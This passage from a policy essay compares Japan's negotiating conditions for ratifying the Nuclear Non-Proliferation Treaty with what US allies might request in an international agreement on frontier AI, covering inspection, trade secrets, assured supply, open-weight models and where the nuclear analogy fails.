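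An ally would keep access to existing AI that members consider safe, but would have to give up building more advanced models. The United States and China would accept the same limit, so the draft avoids the NPT's permanent division of states into two classes. Inspectors would have to check every member with a significant number of chips, starting with the United States and China.

MIRI's draft leaves the details of inspection to later agreements, as the NPT left them to each country and the IAEA. That may be sensible, but Japan spent much of its six-year delay on those details. An ally that ratified such a treaty first would have to negotiate over inspections after giving up its main leverage.

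The second idea is conditional access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts that Klein and Patrick proposed the NPT's bargain as a model for AI in 2024. Countries would give up dangerous uses or capabilities and accept inspection, and the leading countries would share beneficial technology in return. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also draws on the IAEA's mix of accounting, seals and inspections, and would require repairs and closer monitoring after a first violation. It warns that international agreements are hard to enforce when relations between governments are tense.

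This is the bargain most familiar to allies, and the one to which Japan's experience is most relevant. If an AI agreement copied the NPT closely, inspectors would check the countries receiving the technology and leave the leading laboratories largely alone. The recipients would also need to ask what "access" meant. Article IV of the NPT promised the fullest possible exchange of nuclear technology, but it did not stop the United States from delaying Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant.

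Brookings proposes that middle powers pool their money for AI in critical and regulated services, where a country may care more about security and legal control than about price. The effort would not depend on an agreement with Washington or Beijing, and it would give members a second source of supply. International inspectors would have no role because the proposal is not an arms-control scheme, though partners would presumably test the systems they shared.

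This advice conflicts with Japan's current strategy. Brookings recommends concentrating on critical services partly because China is already strong in robotics and industrial AI, the fields Noetra has chosen. Japan has good factory data and robot makers, so its choice may still be reasonable, but Japan cannot assume that other middle powers will want to pay for the same thing.

Middle powers could also try to force larger powers into an agreement by refusing to trade AI chips and services with countries outside it. But the United States could pressure them one at a time, and each would have a reason to leave the group in exchange for better access.

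### Japan's conditions in an AI agreement

The table compares what Japan had obtained by June 1976 with what an ally might now request.

| Japan's condition | What Japan had when it ratified | Possible request in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal inspection | A draft promising treatment like Euratom's, if Japan's own system was as good | Treatment no less favourable than any other ally's |
| Protection of trade secrets | Inspectors limited to agreed points; sensitive designs could stay on site | Testing on the developer's premises, with no copying of weights or training data |
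| Inspection of the leading powers | Voluntary American and British offers, not yet in force | Compulsory inspection of American and Chinese laboratories |
| Assured supply | No guarantee | Written grounds, reasons and notice before any cut-off |
| Defence pledge | A public restatement by President Ford | Help against AI-enabled attacks, including access to defensive models |
| Review and exit | A review after five years and the option of more; withdrawal on three months' notice | Yearly reviews; exit terms that cover chips and models already supplied |

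**Equal inspection** would again depend on what an ally had built at home. Japan's AI Safety Institute could play the role the Nuclear Material Control Center played in the 1970s. According to the *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026), the government intends to improve the institute's ability to evaluate models, trace them and share information in a crisis.

The European Union could take Euratom's role, since it has a common office for general-purpose AI. Britain, Japan and South Korea are outside the EU, as Japan was outside Euratom. They could let the EU negotiate first and then demand the same terms, which worked fairly well for Japan. But a follower gets terms negotiated to suit someone else. Euratom's members cared about inspections as much as Japan did, but they already had the right to reprocess American fuel, so they had no need to bargain for it.

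**Trade secrets** would be harder to protect in AI than in nuclear fuel production. A rival who learned how a Japanese plant made fuel would still have to build a plant, but someone who copied a model's weights could run it on rented computers. The nuclear solution still offers a starting point. Inspectors could run agreed tests and read records of chip use on the developer's premises, and a government could reject individual inspectors. Japanese companies would also want their factory data protected. IDC considers it uncertain whether Noetra's 44 investors will entrust such data even to their own joint project.

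Japan dropped its demand for **inspection of the leading powers** in 1969, but the allies have a much better case for it now. Under the NPT, inspectors went to countries without nuclear weapons because the treaty was meant to stop them from getting any. An agreement on frontier AI would mainly target the most advanced systems, and American and Chinese companies build most of those. Inspecting Noetra while exempting Anthropic would miss the greatest danger. Allies should also be wary of voluntary offers, because the American offer to accept IAEA inspections took thirteen years to come into force and covered few plants at a time.

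Japan's case is most instructive on **assured supply**. Japan ratified without a firm promise of fuel or a clear test for reprocessing. The 1988 agreement was better because it limited when the United States could suspend its consent.

An AI agreement could copy that clause. It could also require Washington to explain a suspension promptly, let existing customers finish urgent work and keep a slightly older model available. The allies still had Anthropic's older models in June 2026, but only because the directive did not cover them. A written standard of normal supply would help allies judge whether a later American condition was an offer or a threat. A president determined to cut off supply could still do so, but the agreement would make the decision slower and more embarrassing.

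The Trump administration might well refuse. Chatham House observes that the administration prefers bilateral partnerships to multilateral decisions, so Japan would probably do better to seek such a clause in a bilateral agreement, as it did for nuclear fuel. The talks between Katayama and Bessent show that two finance ministers can arrange access within weeks. But an informal understanding offers little protection, since Washington issued the June directive without first giving Japan a proper explanation.

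**A defence pledge** would require the United States to share more than it does under the nuclear umbrella. The United States can deter a nuclear attack on Japan without giving it a warhead. To defend Japanese banks against AI that finds flaws in software, someone must search the banks' systems, preferably before the attacker does and with an equally capable model. Access to such a model before an attack would be worth more than a promise of help afterwards. A restated pledge could still matter in domestic politics, as it did for the LDP in 1975, if it addressed a specific doubt about American intentions.

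**Review and exit** would need different timing from the NPT's. Five years between review conferences is too long for AI, and Japan already intends to update its basic plan for AI every year. Exit is also harder to manage, because an ally that had received thousands of chips or a copy of a model's weights could leave and keep them. American officials had the same fear about plutonium in 1977. Suppliers would probably insist that inspections of those goods continue after withdrawal, and the allies could ask in return that supply continue during the notice period.

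### Where the analogy fails

The IAEA was already inspecting nuclear material in Japan when the government signed the NPT, so Japan could argue over how often inspectors visited and where they could go. AI has no comparable agency, agreed measurements or trained international inspectors, so an ally cannot yet know what equal treatment would mean.

Nuclear accounting also fits AI poorly. Inspectors could count chips much as they account for plutonium. If they found all 27,500 at Noetra's new data centre, they would know how much computing was possible, but not whether the chips were running a harmless factory model or training a dangerous new one. For that, they would need records of how the chips had been used and a way to detect falsified records. This is why the MIRI proposal relies on checking chip use as well as tracking chips.

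Frontier AI also differs from nuclear fuel in how much control the supplier keeps. A reactor consumes its fuel, so the supplier keeps its influence through each new order, and the buyer can protect itself with a stockpile. A customer who reaches a model over the internet has nothing to store and can lose access within a day. But a customer who holds the weights can run the model for as long as it has chips and electricity, and the supplier cannot take it back. A copy of the weights in an ally's own secure data centre would therefore protect it better than any promise of continued service. Because such a transfer cannot be reversed, American officials would be reluctant to allow it for the most dangerous models.

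Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, give allies an alternative source of supply, which Japan lacked for enriched uranium in 1975. Leicht thinks Chinese open models are an attractive backup for some uses and carry relatively little risk. In June some American companies rushed to arrange access to foreign open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware. Access to such models reduces Washington's leverage over ordinary business uses. It helps less in cyber defence, where an ally needs a model as good as the attacker's. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI.

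Open weights would also make an AI agreement harder to enforce. Once anyone can download a model, inspectors can no longer account for the copies, and a country can stay outside the agreement without losing access to that model. A treaty modelled on the NPT could restrict future training, but nobody could recall the models developers had already released.

Private companies have a larger role in frontier AI than they had in Japan's negotiations over nuclear fuel, when the American government itself sold enrichment services. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists this among the differences scholars have identified between nuclear technology and AI. The companies' role can help allies. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted its foreign customers back, and the heads of Nvidia and other technology companies reportedly asked the administration to restore access.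 But a developer can also refuse supply for its own reasons. Anthropic had kept Mythos from most of the world for two months before any government ordered it to. An ally might therefore need agreements with several companies as well as with Washington.

The same review cites a view that governments agree less about the risks of AI than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. This comparison understates how hard it was to reach agreement on nuclear weapons. The NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and neither France nor China had joined when Japan ratified it. Agreement on AI may still be harder to reach, because many governments doubt that the most serious dangers are real, while nobody in 1968 doubted that nuclear bombs worked.

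The most important difference is that AI changes much faster than nuclear technology did. Japan ratified the treaty six years and four months after signing it, and the treaty, the reactors and the main suppliers were much the same at the end of that time. An ally that signed an AI agreement in June 2026 and delayed as long would ratify in October 2032. Mythos went from its first announcement to a worldwide dispute in two months, and Noetra's data centre will not open for two years after that. Any list of models or limits on training that negotiators wrote in 2026 would probably be obsolete well before 2032.

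An ally could still copy Japan's method of signing early and holding back ratification until it saw the inspection terms, but it would have only months to use that leverage. It would do better to bargain for rules that still apply when the technology changes, such as equal treatment, notice before access is cut off and regular review, than for access to a particular model. It should also start building its own testing body before the talks begin, because an AI agreement is unlikely to allow the years Japan had to bring its inspection system up to Euratom's standard.
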